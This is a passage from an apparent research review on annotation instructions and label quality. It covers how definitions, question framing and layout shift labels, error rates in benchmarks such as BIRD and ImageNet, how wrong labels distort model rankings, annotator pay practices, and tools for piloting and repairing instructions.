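An ordinary quality check would have missed this. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 sentences from each dataset by hand, they agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of the crowdworkers' labels. The sentences were fine individually, but patterns across the whole set revealed their labels. The three models date from 2023. The experiment had no version without examples, so it can't show whether the models were copying the examples or repeating their own habits. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times,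 for example.

*In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) reports a more controlled test, in which researchers varied the bias of the examples in a prompt. As the example records of criminal reoffending became more biased, so did the records that two small models generated, even when the prompt did not ask the models to imitate the examples.

### Definitions and questions that move the labels

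A definition can shift annotators' answers even when they only choose labels and so can't copy text from the instructions. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* with 354 Americans, who rated news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, the researchers wrote three definitions based on different ideas in the literature, each in a short and a long version, and assigned them at random.

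The content of the definition affected ratings more than its length did. For linguistic bias, the average rating was 3.77 when the definition was about loaded word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar that obscures who did what, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. Two teams using different definitions could therefore report different amounts of linguistic bias, even if all their annotators followed the instructions. The content of the definition also slightly affected ratings of gender, political and context bias. Length affected only ratings of linguistic bias, and by less than content did.

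Even the largest of these effects explains only about 4% of the variation in ratings, so the definition shifted the average but was a weak predictor of any one person's rating. Annotators who had the same definition disagreed a lot, with an alpha of 0.39 overall and 0.17 for linguistic bias. Wessel and colleagues also tested four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2026, and changing the definition generally moved the models' ratings more than people's.

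A requester can also change the labels by asking annotators about facts instead of asking for a verdict, even though both methods should logically give the same result. Suppose a forum bans obscene, threatening or insulting comments. The requester can ask whether a comment breaks the rule, or ask whether it has each of the three features and work out the verdict from the answers. The second approach follows the usual advice to break a task into simple pieces.

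Asking people factual questions about an item's features can produce different labels from asking them whether the item breaks a rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches using made-up rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments, with 20 MTurk workers labeling each of 2,000 items per rule in each way. Factual questions produced more violations under all four rules. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Telling workers what the factual questions were for did not remove the difference. Models trained on the factual answers also wrongly flagged more items than models trained on direct judgments about the rules.

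Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation, though they did not test this explanation. They treat the direct verdicts as correct because the aim is to reproduce human judgement. A requester who thinks people are too lenient about a rule might prefer the factual answers. Few requesters would realise that their choice of question also decides how strict the labels will be.

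Even the layout of the screen has some effect on labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) gave 917 annotators the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, but arranged the questions in five different ways. Annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, and 33.5% when they answered the hate speech question for all their tweets first. The effect on BERT models trained on these labels was smaller, with accuracy at detecting hate speech, averaged over tweets with and without it, ranging from 68% to 70% across the arrangements.

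### The same instructions with different readers

Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, tested whether annotators' backgrounds influence labels more under some instructions than others. Annotators decided whether sentences about cloning or the minimum wage contained an argument, using instructions adapted from four earlier projects. Under the least strict instructions, any opinionated claim counted as an argument, while the strictest required evidence for or against a position.

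The annotators were 1,013 Americans in four groups: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each person received one of the four sets of instructions at random and labelled about ten sentences. Each of the 600 sentences received 16 labels, one for every combination of group and instructions.

The share of sentences that annotators marked as arguments did not differ significantly by politics or gender under the least strict instructions, but it did under the other three sets. With those three, men and conservatives, especially conservative men, marked more sentences as arguments. A requester who used one of them would get a different dataset from mostly liberal women than from mostly conservative men. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues think this happened to an existing dataset, because its labels best matched those of liberals, mostly liberal women.

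People can disagree about individual sentences even when their totals are similar, and agreement under the least strict instructions was also low. The researchers conclude that the complexity of the instructions does not explain the gaps between groups. Four sets of instructions are too few to settle that question, and they differed in too many ways to show which wording caused a gap.

When the researchers tested a model, its scores depended more on the instructions than on which group had labeled the data. They trained BERT on about 17,000 sentences from the existing dataset and scored it against each group's new labels. Its F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) differed by at most 0.04 between groups under the same instructions, but by 0.11 to 0.13 between instructions within the same group.

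### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

Whether such differences between annotators are a problem depends on what the requester wants to know. Röttger and colleagues' distinction between prescriptive instructions, which impose one view, and descriptive ones, which invite each annotator's own, makes this explicit. Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment to show how far apart the two can be. They randomly divided 60 MTurk workers into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

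| Group | What annotators saw | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed instructions | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group is the most useful for judging ordinary practice. The researchers asked its members for objective judgements and gave them a one-sentence definition, but they disagreed as much as the people who gave their own opinions, and about the same tweets. A requester who supplies only a short definition may therefore think annotators applied a rule when they mostly gave their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues consider this the worst outcome, because the labels neither reflect one view consistently nor give a usable picture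 of many views. They reviewed 11 datasets of hateful or abusive language and judged only five to be very closely aligned with either approach.

Agreement was probably lower than it would be for typical tweets, because the researchers picked tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. This does not affect the comparison between groups.

Extra text probably helps most when it settles cases that the short version leaves open. This may explain why the longer definitions in Wessel and colleagues' study barely raised agreement (an alpha of 0.40 against 0.35), despite the strong result for detailed instructions. Those definitions only explained the same idea further and deliberately left out borderline cases.

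High agreement in the prescriptive group does not mean its labels are right. The original annotators had labelled half of the 200 tweets hateful. The kappa formula implies that the prescriptive group used one of the two labels about 83% of the time, so at least a third of its labels contradict the original ones. This could happen even if both sets of annotators followed their instructions faithfully.

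### Why a standard based on agreement would misjudge descriptive tasks

In a prescriptive task, low agreement means that annotators misapplied the instructions or the instructions were inadequate, and the requester should find out which and fix it. In a descriptive task, low agreement may accurately reflect differences of opinion. If half the public finds a joke about a politician offensive, good labels should be split. Röttger and colleagues argue that kappa can at best measure how subjective such a task is, not how good the labels are.

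One recent guide recommends requiring a kappa of at least 0.8, which would rule out the descriptive group's labels. A requester could reach that threshold by adding rules, but the labels would then no longer be a survey of opinion. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found the highest agreement between annotators who shared a gender or political leaning, so a requester could also raise the score by recruiting similar people, but this would leave out people who disagree.

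Descriptive labels still need quality control, because careless answers also lower agreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes deciding in advance how much disagreement a task should produce. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one correct answer, so any disagreement is noise. Tasks that require people to draw on their own experiences and beliefs are at the other extreme.

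Researchers can also examine the disagreement afterwards. In *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in online arguments, annotators decided whether comments contained a story, and their agreement reached a kappa of only 0.40. The researchers analysed the labels further and concluded that the annotators had stable differences in perspective. Stable differences can't come from carelessness, but they can come from annotators who consistently misread a definition. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) separates disagreement caused by vague criteria from disagreement over items that support several labels. Tighter definitions can fix the first kind, while the second calls for allowing more than one label per item.

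Labels from descriptive tasks are better judged by whose opinions they represent and how many people gave them. Most of the datasets Röttger and colleagues reviewed had three to five annotators per item. If 30% of people find a comment offensive, about a third of random three-person panels will include nobody who does (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and 78% of panels will label it inoffensive by majority vote. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. One project they cite collected opinions from 641 people, but on only 15 items.

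## How much of the error in published datasets comes from poor instructions?

Nobody has measured this share. Recent audits of well-known test sets have found wrong labels in from under 1% to more than 60% of the items, but none reports how many errors better instructions would have prevented. Some audits sort the errors by type, and their results suggest that rules missing from the instructions are a substantial cause, alongside ignorance of the subject, carelessness and faults in the items themselves.

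### Error rates in current test sets

The highest error rates come from tests of whether AI systems can translate English questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. Annotators wrote both the questions and the SQL answers. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two such tests, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow. They found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD items (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider items with public answers (62.8%). An AI agent ran trial queries against each database and flagged suspicious items, which two researchers then checked independently. The researchers also looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same database and, for BIRD, added errors from an earlier audit.

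Other audits of BIRD give lower figures. The earlier audit, by SQL experts, found errors in 32.3% of the same items. *SALUS* (2026), which combines the verdicts of several AI agents, estimates an error rate of 37% for the full development set from which the 498 items come. Jin and Zhu had to correct 48 of the 100 items they drew at random from that set.

Estimates for ImageNet vary just as much. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and researchers use its 50,000 validation images to test image classifiers. A 2021 audit estimated that 5.8% of the labels were wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel the images and estimated that about 12% were wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, calculated 11.1% from those new labels after leaving out images the annotators were unsure about, and 15.7%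 from the labels of another relabelling project.

The two relabelling projects agree on whether the original label was right for 86% of images. Because each project rejects few labels, they would agree on about 77% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.4. The figures also imply that only about 6% of images have an original label that both projects reject. A measured error rate therefore depends partly on the auditors' own rules.

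Simple tasks can have far fewer errors. The task in CIFAR-10 is to assign each small picture to one of only ten categories. Guo compared the test labels with about 50 human votes per image, and the most common vote contradicted the label for 0.8% of images.

Klie and colleagues list four older error rates for widely used datasets:

| Dataset | What the labels record | Error rate | How researchers obtained it |
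|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, test split | Names in news articles | 6.1% | Two teams looked for and corrected wrong labels, one of them with help from models |
| ImageNet | The object in a photograph | 5.8% | Software flagged labels that a model rejected, and people checked those |
| TACRED | How two names in a sentence are related | 23.9% | A team had crowdworkers relabel the dataset |
| GoEmotions | Emotions in Reddit comments | Up to 30% | An archived web page gives the estimate |

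People checked only the ImageNet labels that the software had flagged, so 5.8% is better read as a minimum. The GoEmotions figure is the weakest of the four because it does not come from a research paper. Readers can also reasonably disagree about the emotion in a short comment, so a differing second opinion doesn't prove the label wrong.

### What wrong labels do to scores

On a test with 6% wrong labels, a perfect model scores 94%. A model can score higher only by reproducing some of the mistakes, and this can reverse the order of two models. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 60 of them with wrong labels:

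| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 940 correctly labelled questions | 900 | 890 |
| Right answers to the 60 mislabelled questions | 60 | 30 |
| Answers that match a wrong label | 0 | 30 |
| True accuracy | 96% | 92% |
| Score on the test | 90% | 92% |

A model can score higher on a test by reproducing the annotators' mistakes. This seems to have happened on RVL-CDIP, a test in which models sort scanned documents into types. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong and discusses a score of 98.8%. If that estimate is right, a model with that score must reproduce nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels, because it contradicts only 1.2% of all labels. It could hardly do this unless the mistakes followed patterns also present in its training data. Successive versions of LayoutLM, a family of models for reading documents, differ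 on this test by only 0.19 to 0.82 points, so the estimated error rate is much larger than the improvements the test is meant to measure.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for items that stronger models were more likely to get "wrong", which suggests a bad label. On such items in tests where models judge which answer is better, one high-scoring model agreed with the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the tests, or that its developers may have tuned it to them.

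The effect on rankings varies a lot. Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD items and re-ran 16 systems on them. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and the systems moved five places on average. One rose from seventh to joint first when its score went from 62% to 81%, and the previous leader fell to seventh. The sample was small, but before the corrections its ranking of the systems was similar to that of the full development set (a rank correlation of 0.85). The correlation between the rankings before and after the corrections was only 0.32.

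Better grading explains only part of this change. Jin and Zhu also rewrote 19 of the questions and corrected the background notes for 17 items, so the systems had clearer tasks as well as fairer grading.

Correcting labels changed model rankings less in tests of image recognition. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that a strong classifier could not recognise, and according to the newer relabelling, 32% of those that came from ImageNet have no correct label. Guo rescored models on these images with corrected labels, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* that correcting four datasets changed models' scores but mostly kept their order.

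Errors that lower every model's score by a similar amount don't change the ranking, but models with close scores are more likely to be misranked. According to *SALUS*, BIRD's estimated error rate makes any gap under about 5 points unreliable, and the top system can't be reliably separated from the next 20.

### Why the labels were wrong

Jin and Zhu give the most detailed breakdown by type of error. They did not assign causes, so the causes in the last column below are only a rough match. An item can have several errors, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

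| What went wrong | BIRD (263 wrong items) | Spider (76 wrong items) | Example | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | 29% | 49% | Swapping longitude and latitude | Careless work |
| The annotator misunderstood the database | 58% | 58% | Confusing a post's editors with its owner | Missing context |
| The annotator got a fact about the subject wrong | 11% | 12% | Treating "K-12", which includes kindergarten, as grades 1 to 12 | Hard items |
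| The question is ambiguous | 30% | 24% | Asking for the "doctor's diagnosis" when two tables record one | Unclear rules |

Annotators wrote BIRD's questions, so an ambiguous question may be their own mistake and not a fault in the instructions they received. The last row therefore does not necessarily show the share of errors that poor instructions caused. A rule such as "say which column the answer should come from" might have prevented some of the ambiguous questions, if BIRD's makers did not already have one.

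Better guidance could also have prevented some errors in the other rows. Five BIRD queries about schools fail to exclude school districts. One column separates the two, but annotators had described it as "unuseful" in the database notes. Correcting that note could have prevented all five errors. However, instructions can't reasonably be expected to warn about every function that takes longitude before latitude.

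In ImageNet, the original label was usually the search term that had retrieved the picture. Volkov and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the use of minimally trained crowdworkers and to categories with overlapping definitions. Some images were also hard to label. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to a non-expert. The team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

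ImageNet also lacked a good rule for choosing a label when a picture shows several objects. About 30% of the images have a correct label but also contain other labelled objects, nearly three times the share with a wrong label. Guo counts the labels on these multi-object images as correct. An auditor who thought the label should name the most prominent object would reject some of them and report a higher error rate.

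Annotators who follow their instructions can also appear to have made errors. Penquitt and colleagues had crowdworkers re-annotate photographs from four datasets in which annotators had originally drawn boxes around objects. At least 11 people judged the category of each object. Missing boxes were the main error in all four datasets. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, the researchers found 22,710 unmarked objects, or 57% of the number originally marked. But that count includes objects in regions that KITTI's makers had designated "don't care", so an annotator who followed the instructions would appear to have missed them. When the researchers counted only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and whose category the crowdworkers largely agreed on, the number fell to 961, or 2.4%.

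Software, rather than annotators, assigned some of the wrong labels in published datasets. Land and Bikel examined seven tests for language models and for judges of their answers, and traced the errors they inspected to three sources. The most common was a mechanical rule that software had applied. In one case, two answers to a geometry problem both gave the correct angle, but the label favoured the short one over the one with numbered steps because of how the test's makers had generated the pair. The makers had copied other mistakes from older datasets, and the remaining errors were in items without a single best answer. Better instructions for annotators would not have prevented the copied mistakes, and Land and Bikel don't report how many errors came from each source.

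Hard items are difficult to separate from wrong labels because models fail on both. Guo looked at the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label and 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of one object for which no model named anything present, which is what someone building a hard test would want. People who build tests by keeping the items that models fail will therefore collect label errors.

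Interviews give a fuller list of causes, but not the share of errors due to each. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 people from companies and research institutes that work on automated driving. The researchers identified 18 recurring types of error, including ambiguous instructions, and often traced one type to several causes. They attributed objects in the wrong category to unclear boundaries between categories, tired annotators and poor checking. One interviewee pointed out that nobody can write explicit rules for unforeseen situations.

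*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) matches these 18 error types with changes to the written requirements that might prevent them, such as listing every attribute that annotators must record. It offers no remedy for fatigue. The paper shows which errors better written requirements could plausibly address, but not how often each occurs.

### Why no audit can split the errors

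An auditor needs the original instructions to tell whether an annotator broke a rule or the instructions lacked one, and most researchers don't publish their instructions. The causes also overlap, and an auditor who sees only a wrong label can't tell whether the annotator was tired or the instructions were too long.

Auditors don't agree on what counts as ambiguous. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a re-annotation of two datasets of sentences translated into formal logic, counts ambiguous sentences separately from errors. But it acknowledges that there are no standard criteria for ambiguity and that other ways of counting may be equally defensible.

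An experiment can avoid these problems by changing only the instructions. In the surgical-image experiment, adding text and pictures to brief instructions cut the average rate of severe errors from about 20% to 12%, so weak instructions accounted for around two-fifths of the severe errors. That fraction may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers wrote the brief instructions themselves for the comparison. Error rates of 6%, 12% or 50% in published datasets therefore don't measure how much error results from the lack of a standard for instructions, because they also include errors that no instructions would have prevented.

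### Why more annotators can't replace a missing rule

Requesters often collect several labels per item and keep the most common one. This works well against carelessness. Suppose five annotators mark comments as toxic or not toxic, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942

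Now suppose that 10% of the comments insult somebody's work, the requester considers these toxic, and the instructions don't mention them. If all the annotators decide that such comments are harmless, the majority is wrong every time. Accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.942 ≈ 0.848, and hiring more people can't lift it above 90%:

| Annotators per comment | Majority is right, complete instructions | Majority is right, rule missing |
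|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 89.0% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 89.9% |

Measuring agreement between annotators would not reveal the problem. Two annotators who are each right about 80% of ordinary comments agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. They always agree on the comments they misread in the same way, so raw agreement rises to about 71% while accuracy falls.

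The gap is easier to notice if annotators fill it differently. If each is equally likely to call an insult to someone's work toxic or harmless, the majority vote on those comments is random. Five annotators then reach about 89.8% accuracy, with a ceiling of 95%, and the requester can see that they repeatedly disagree about the same kind of comment.

Real annotators' mistakes probably fall between these extremes. Volkov and colleagues write that majority votes in crowdsourcing reduce random errors but leave systematic ones in place. BIRD's makers had annotators work separately and experts review the results, but Jin and Zhu still found misunderstandings repeated across questions about the same database.

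### Refusing to pay for ambiguous work

A requester who mistakes a missing rule for carelessness may refuse to pay the annotators. In nine months of fieldwork among data labellers and other AI training workers in China, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025, *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training*) found that managers often took low agreement for error and refused to pay. Harvey and colleagues object to refusing to pay as a labour practice and add that it can't solve the problem if the task is ambiguous or impossible. The next group of annotators would face the same problem.

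An earlier conference paper from the same project, *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (2024), reports that clients typically required an accuracy of more than 95%, and one worker mentioned targets of 98% and 99%. Reviewers and quality inspectors checked the labels before the client's own staff did, and work that fell short went back for revision. The companies enforced the targets with pay deductions, suspensions and compulsory unpaid retraining.

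A careful annotator can miss an accuracy target because the instructions lack one rule. If 10% of comments insult somebody's work and the reviewer considers them toxic, an annotator who considers them harmless and makes no other mistakes scores 90%. Retraining would help only if the trainer explained the rule.

Workers sometimes bear the cost of faulty data. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) reproduces instructions for labelling laser scans. Some of the scans were faulty and showed stationary objects sliding around. The client could not use these scans, and the instructions included a warning in capitals that workers would not be paid for working on them. Workers had to check every scan for this fault before they started.

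*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a finding that 94% of crowdworkers have had work rejected or gone unpaid, and reports that rejections often result from unclear instructions and a lack of ways to give feedback. The 94% covers all rejections, including justified ones, so it doesn't measure how often unclear instructions cost workers money.

Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and found that the threat of losing pay also pushes annotators to guess what the requester wants. If they all make the same wrong guess about insults to someone's work, the requester sees high agreement and has no reason to look for a missing rule.

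## Can unclear instructions be found and repaired before labelling starts?

Requesters can find and fix many unclear instructions before the main round of labelling, often for a few dollars. They usually have a few people try the task and check where those people go wrong. This works better when the requester fills the trial with difficult items or asks workers to look for them. Small trials still miss rare cases, so large projects often have to change their instructions after labelling has begun.

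### The revision cycle

Most academic guides recommend a cycle much like the one Boudoua and colleagues describe: label a small batch, measure the quality, fix whatever went wrong and label another batch. Klie and colleagues treat pilots as the first few rounds of this cycle. The fix may be a clearer rule, but it may also be more training, a different set of labels or different annotators. Once several batches reach acceptable quality, the requester can make the batches larger and check less.

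Klie and colleagues found that few teams report running a pilot, and they advise including as many difficult items in it as possible. A random sample of comments might contain no insults to someone's edits, and the requester would then discover the missing rule halfway through the main round, when fixing it could mean relabelling. Klie and colleagues also suggest timing the annotators to estimate the cost of the full project.

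The Linguistic Data Consortium, a major producer of language datasets, uses a more thorough version of the cycle. According to *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021), trusted annotators discuss disagreements and difficult cases until they agree on an answer, and the team then updates the instructions. The consortium also writes a decision tree for common ambiguous cases, which could show annotators which rule takes priority when two conflict.

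### How much of the improvement is practice?

Agreement usually rises over successive rounds, but the annotators are also getting better at the task. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects in *LazyReview*. Their annotators read extracts from peer reviews of language-processing papers and labelled the type of "lazy thinking" in each, such as dismissing a paper as not novel without citing earlier work. Two PhD students labelled extracts under three versions of the instructions as the team developed them. The team then recruited new annotators, who had no part in writing the instructions, to repeat the work:

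| Version of the instructions | Extracts | Original annotators' kappa | New annotators' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conference's existing rules for reviewers | 50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Two more categories, fuller descriptions, clearer names | The same 50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| An example added for each category | 50 new ones | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The original annotators gained 0.21 and the new ones 0.16, so helping to develop the instructions explains at most about a quarter of the original annotators' gain. Practice could explain some of the rest, because the new annotators seem to have worked through the versions in order and, in the second round, labelled extracts they had already seen. Some gain from experience is likely, since Klie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which more intensive training went with higher agreement.

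The samples are also small. If annotators would agree by chance 15% of the time, the standard error of each kappa is about 0.08, and the rise from 0.36 to 0.48 is about one standard error of the difference. The last round used new extracts, which may have been easier.

The original annotators agreed more on the categories that the team had given clearer names, which is some evidence that the wording helped. A better test would give each of the three versions to a different pair of new annotators and have every pair label the same extracts.

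### A nine-dollar trial

A trial can also show that annotators have misunderstood what to submit. In *Early Experiences with Crowdsourcing Airway Annotations in Chest CT* (2017), Cheplygina, Perez-Rovira and colleagues asked MTurk workers to outline airways in images from a child's lung scan. Workers had to draw one outline around the inside of the airway and another around its outer wall, or a small circle in the corner if they saw no airway.

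The first trial used a freehand drawing tool. Most workers made an attempt, but many outlined blood vessels, drew only one outline or drew shapes that were not ellipses. The researchers switched to a tool that draws only ellipses and collected 900 annotations of 90 images. They could not use 610 of these, mostly because the worker had drawn only one ellipse (445) or none (133). In 244 of the 445, the worker had adjusted the ellipse, which suggests that they were trying to do the task but had not understood that it needed two.

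Workers earned $0.10 for ten images, so this trial cost about $9 before Amazon's fees. The researchers planned to annotate scans of 24 patients. At the same rate and with similar scans, that would have cost about $730, and two-thirds of the work could have been useless.

The trial also exposed a fault in the form. A single ellipse could mean that the worker had misunderstood, submitted spam or correctly reported that there was no airway. Some of the 610 "unusable" annotations may therefore have been correct. A separate "no airway" button would have removed this confusion without changing the wording.

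Cheplygina and colleagues considered making the form reject anything but two ellipses, or adding a step-by-step tutorial, but thought custom software too costly for beginners. They planned to simplify the instructions and collect 20 annotations per image instead of 10. Collecting more annotations would yield more usable ones, but only simpler instructions would reduce the misunderstanding.

### Asking workers to find the gaps

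An ordinary pilot reveals only the problems that happen to come up. Pradhan and colleagues designed a method called FIND-RESOLVE-LABEL, in which workers search for problems before any labelling starts. They tested it on the question "Is there a dog in this image?", which has no rule for wolves, cartoons or statues. The method has three steps:

1. **Find.** Workers read the draft instructions and one ambiguous example from the requester. They search the web for a different image that the instructions don't settle, and add a short tag such as "toy dog" to name the problem.
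2. **Resolve.** The requester looks through the images and clicks to mark each useful one as a "yes" or a "no". The software adds these rulings to the instructions.
3. **Label.** Workers label a sample using the new instructions. If the labels are not good enough, the requester repeats the first two steps.

The Find step needed its own pilot. Some workers sent in pictures that were ambiguous in general, like those a web search for "ambiguous image" returns, and others repeated the requester's example, so the researchers rewrote the step to rule out both. Workers also found meanings the researchers had not thought of. One submitted a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", a standard term for small breeds. Another sent a photograph of a man, which the researchers took for spam until they recognised the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

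When workers could see what earlier workers had found, 14 of 15 submitted a valid example, compared with 9 of 15 who worked alone. The number of useful new ambiguities barely changed, at 5 and 4.

To test the Label step, the researchers wrote three questions and gave each two possible meanings, making six tasks. Nine workers labelled each of 40 images under every version of the instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct labels:

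| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous images | Tags only | Images and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs only | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Dog: also wolves and foxes | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Fake dog: animals that look like dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Fake dog: statues, cartoons and other objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
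| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

Tags for ambiguous cases beat random examples in all six tasks, but the gain varied widely. It was 25 points when "dog" included wolves and 20 points when "fake dog" meant a lookalike animal. It was under 2 points when "fake dog" meant an object or "toy dog" meant a toy, since most people would assume those meanings. Tags therefore help most when the requester intends an unusual meaning. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that tags alone work better than tags with images, but the average difference is under a point, and tags with images did better in two tasks.

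Random examples can even lower accuracy. In the task that counted wolves and foxes as dogs, workers labelled 37% of these animals correctly with no examples and only 15% with random ones. Tags raised accuracy to 74%, still well below the 98% for cartoons. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that workers need some knowledge of species to tell a wolf from a dog, and a ruling can't supply that knowledge.

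Workers also applied rulings to cases they had not seen. After learning that a robot dog did not count, they correctly rejected 100% of stuffed toys, up from 22% with no examples, so a requester may not need a ruling for every case. But with tags, accuracy fell from 100% to 91% on ordinary dogs and from 89% to 80% on one group of ambiguous images that the examples didn't cover. The numbers of labels are small, but these drops suggest that rulings about odd cases can make workers doubt easy ones.

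The accuracy gains would be smaller on an ordinary dataset, because the researchers deliberately chose many ambiguous images, including some from the Find step. With random examples, workers labelled 42% of the ambiguous images correctly in the task that included wolves. If 5% of the images in a real dataset were ambiguous and rulings raised accuracy on them from 42% to 90%, overall accuracy would rise by 2.4 points. The researchers also acted as the requesters, so the experiment doesn't show how well a busy outsider would choose and label the examples.

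For toxicity, workers could look for comments that the definition doesn't clearly classify and give them tags such as "insult to someone's work". But there is no equivalent of an image search for finding such comments, and Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of data may need other search tools.

### Tools for drafting and testing tasks

Several research teams have built software to help requesters with parts of this process. The simplest kind helps them write the instructions. Fantasktic (2012) offered a form with advice for each part of a task, a preview of the workers' view of the task, and a tutorial generated from the requester's sample answers. According to *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018), only the form improved workers' answers.

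A program can also check the text. Manam, Thomas and Quinn (2022) built *TaskLint*, which warns about problems such as a temperature without units or a name that could refer to several places. Twenty beginners wrote 60 tasks and then revised them using the warnings, 154 of which they rated as useful out of 330. MTurk workers' odds of a correct answer were 1.58 times as high with the revised tasks, enough to raise accuracy from 50% to about 61%. No comparison group revised its tasks without the warnings, so some of the gain may have come from revision alone. TaskLint catches ambiguous words and numbers, but none of its checks would reveal that a definition of toxicity has no rule for insults to someone's edits.

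Other tools rely on workers. With *Prototype Tasks*, by Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues, three to seven workers try a draft on a few items and leave comments. Seven experienced requesters each designed three tasks and revised them after such a trial. The researchers then ran both versions with different workers, and the requesters compared the results without knowing which version had produced them. They preferred the revised task's results 51 times and the original's 31 times. The advantage is modest, and the statistical test treated the 82 judgements as independent although they came from only seven people. About half of the workers' comments concerned the interface and accessibility.

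*Sprout*, by Bragg, Mausam and Weld, is designed to find rules missing from the instructions. Workers label a sample, and the software picks out items on which they disagree. Other workers decide whether each item is truly ambiguous. They write a rule for it if it is, or a test question with an explanation if it isn't. The software groups the suggestions so that the requester can see, for example, that many people were unsure about toy cars.

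In a trial with 11 students as requesters, most preferred Sprout to sorting the items themselves. One wanted to sort items alone first, so that workers' suggestions would not influence her idea of the task. For a task about cars, two experts rated the instructions written with Sprout 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale, but with so few requesters the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). They saw no difference for a task about travel websites. The study did not measure whether the instructions led to better labels.

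TaskMate (2019) leaves more of the writing to workers, who identify and resolve ambiguities in a short draft. Manam and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TaskMate, say this approach costs more and delays the results.

WingIt deals with unclear instructions only after labelling has started. A worker who finds a problem can ask a question or edit the instructions, but must also guess what the requester wants. Manam and Quinn tested it on 34 web-search tasks in which they had planted 65 ambiguities. Workers could evidently find gaps in the instructions, but they needed the requester to fill them. When a requester confirmed or corrected each guess within three minutes, about 63% of answers were right, compared with 39% for workers with no way to ask. When workers went ahead with their guesses, accuracy was about 41%, about the same as without the tool. Wrong guesses became part of the instructions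 and misled later workers.

### Cost and when to stop

Workers' pay is usually a small part of the cost of a trial. In Sprout's experiment, three workers examined each of 300 car images and were each paid $0.05 an image, for a total of $45. The requester's time probably costs more, so these tools try to reduce each decision to a click.

Fixing labels later can cost far more than labelling properly at the start. An interviewee in *RE for AI in Practice*, another interview study of automated driving by Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), said that fixing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much. This is one person's estimate, and it includes errors from cheap labour and too little checking as well as from poor instructions. Another team skipped early planning to save money and later found that its instructions covered unusual cases poorly.

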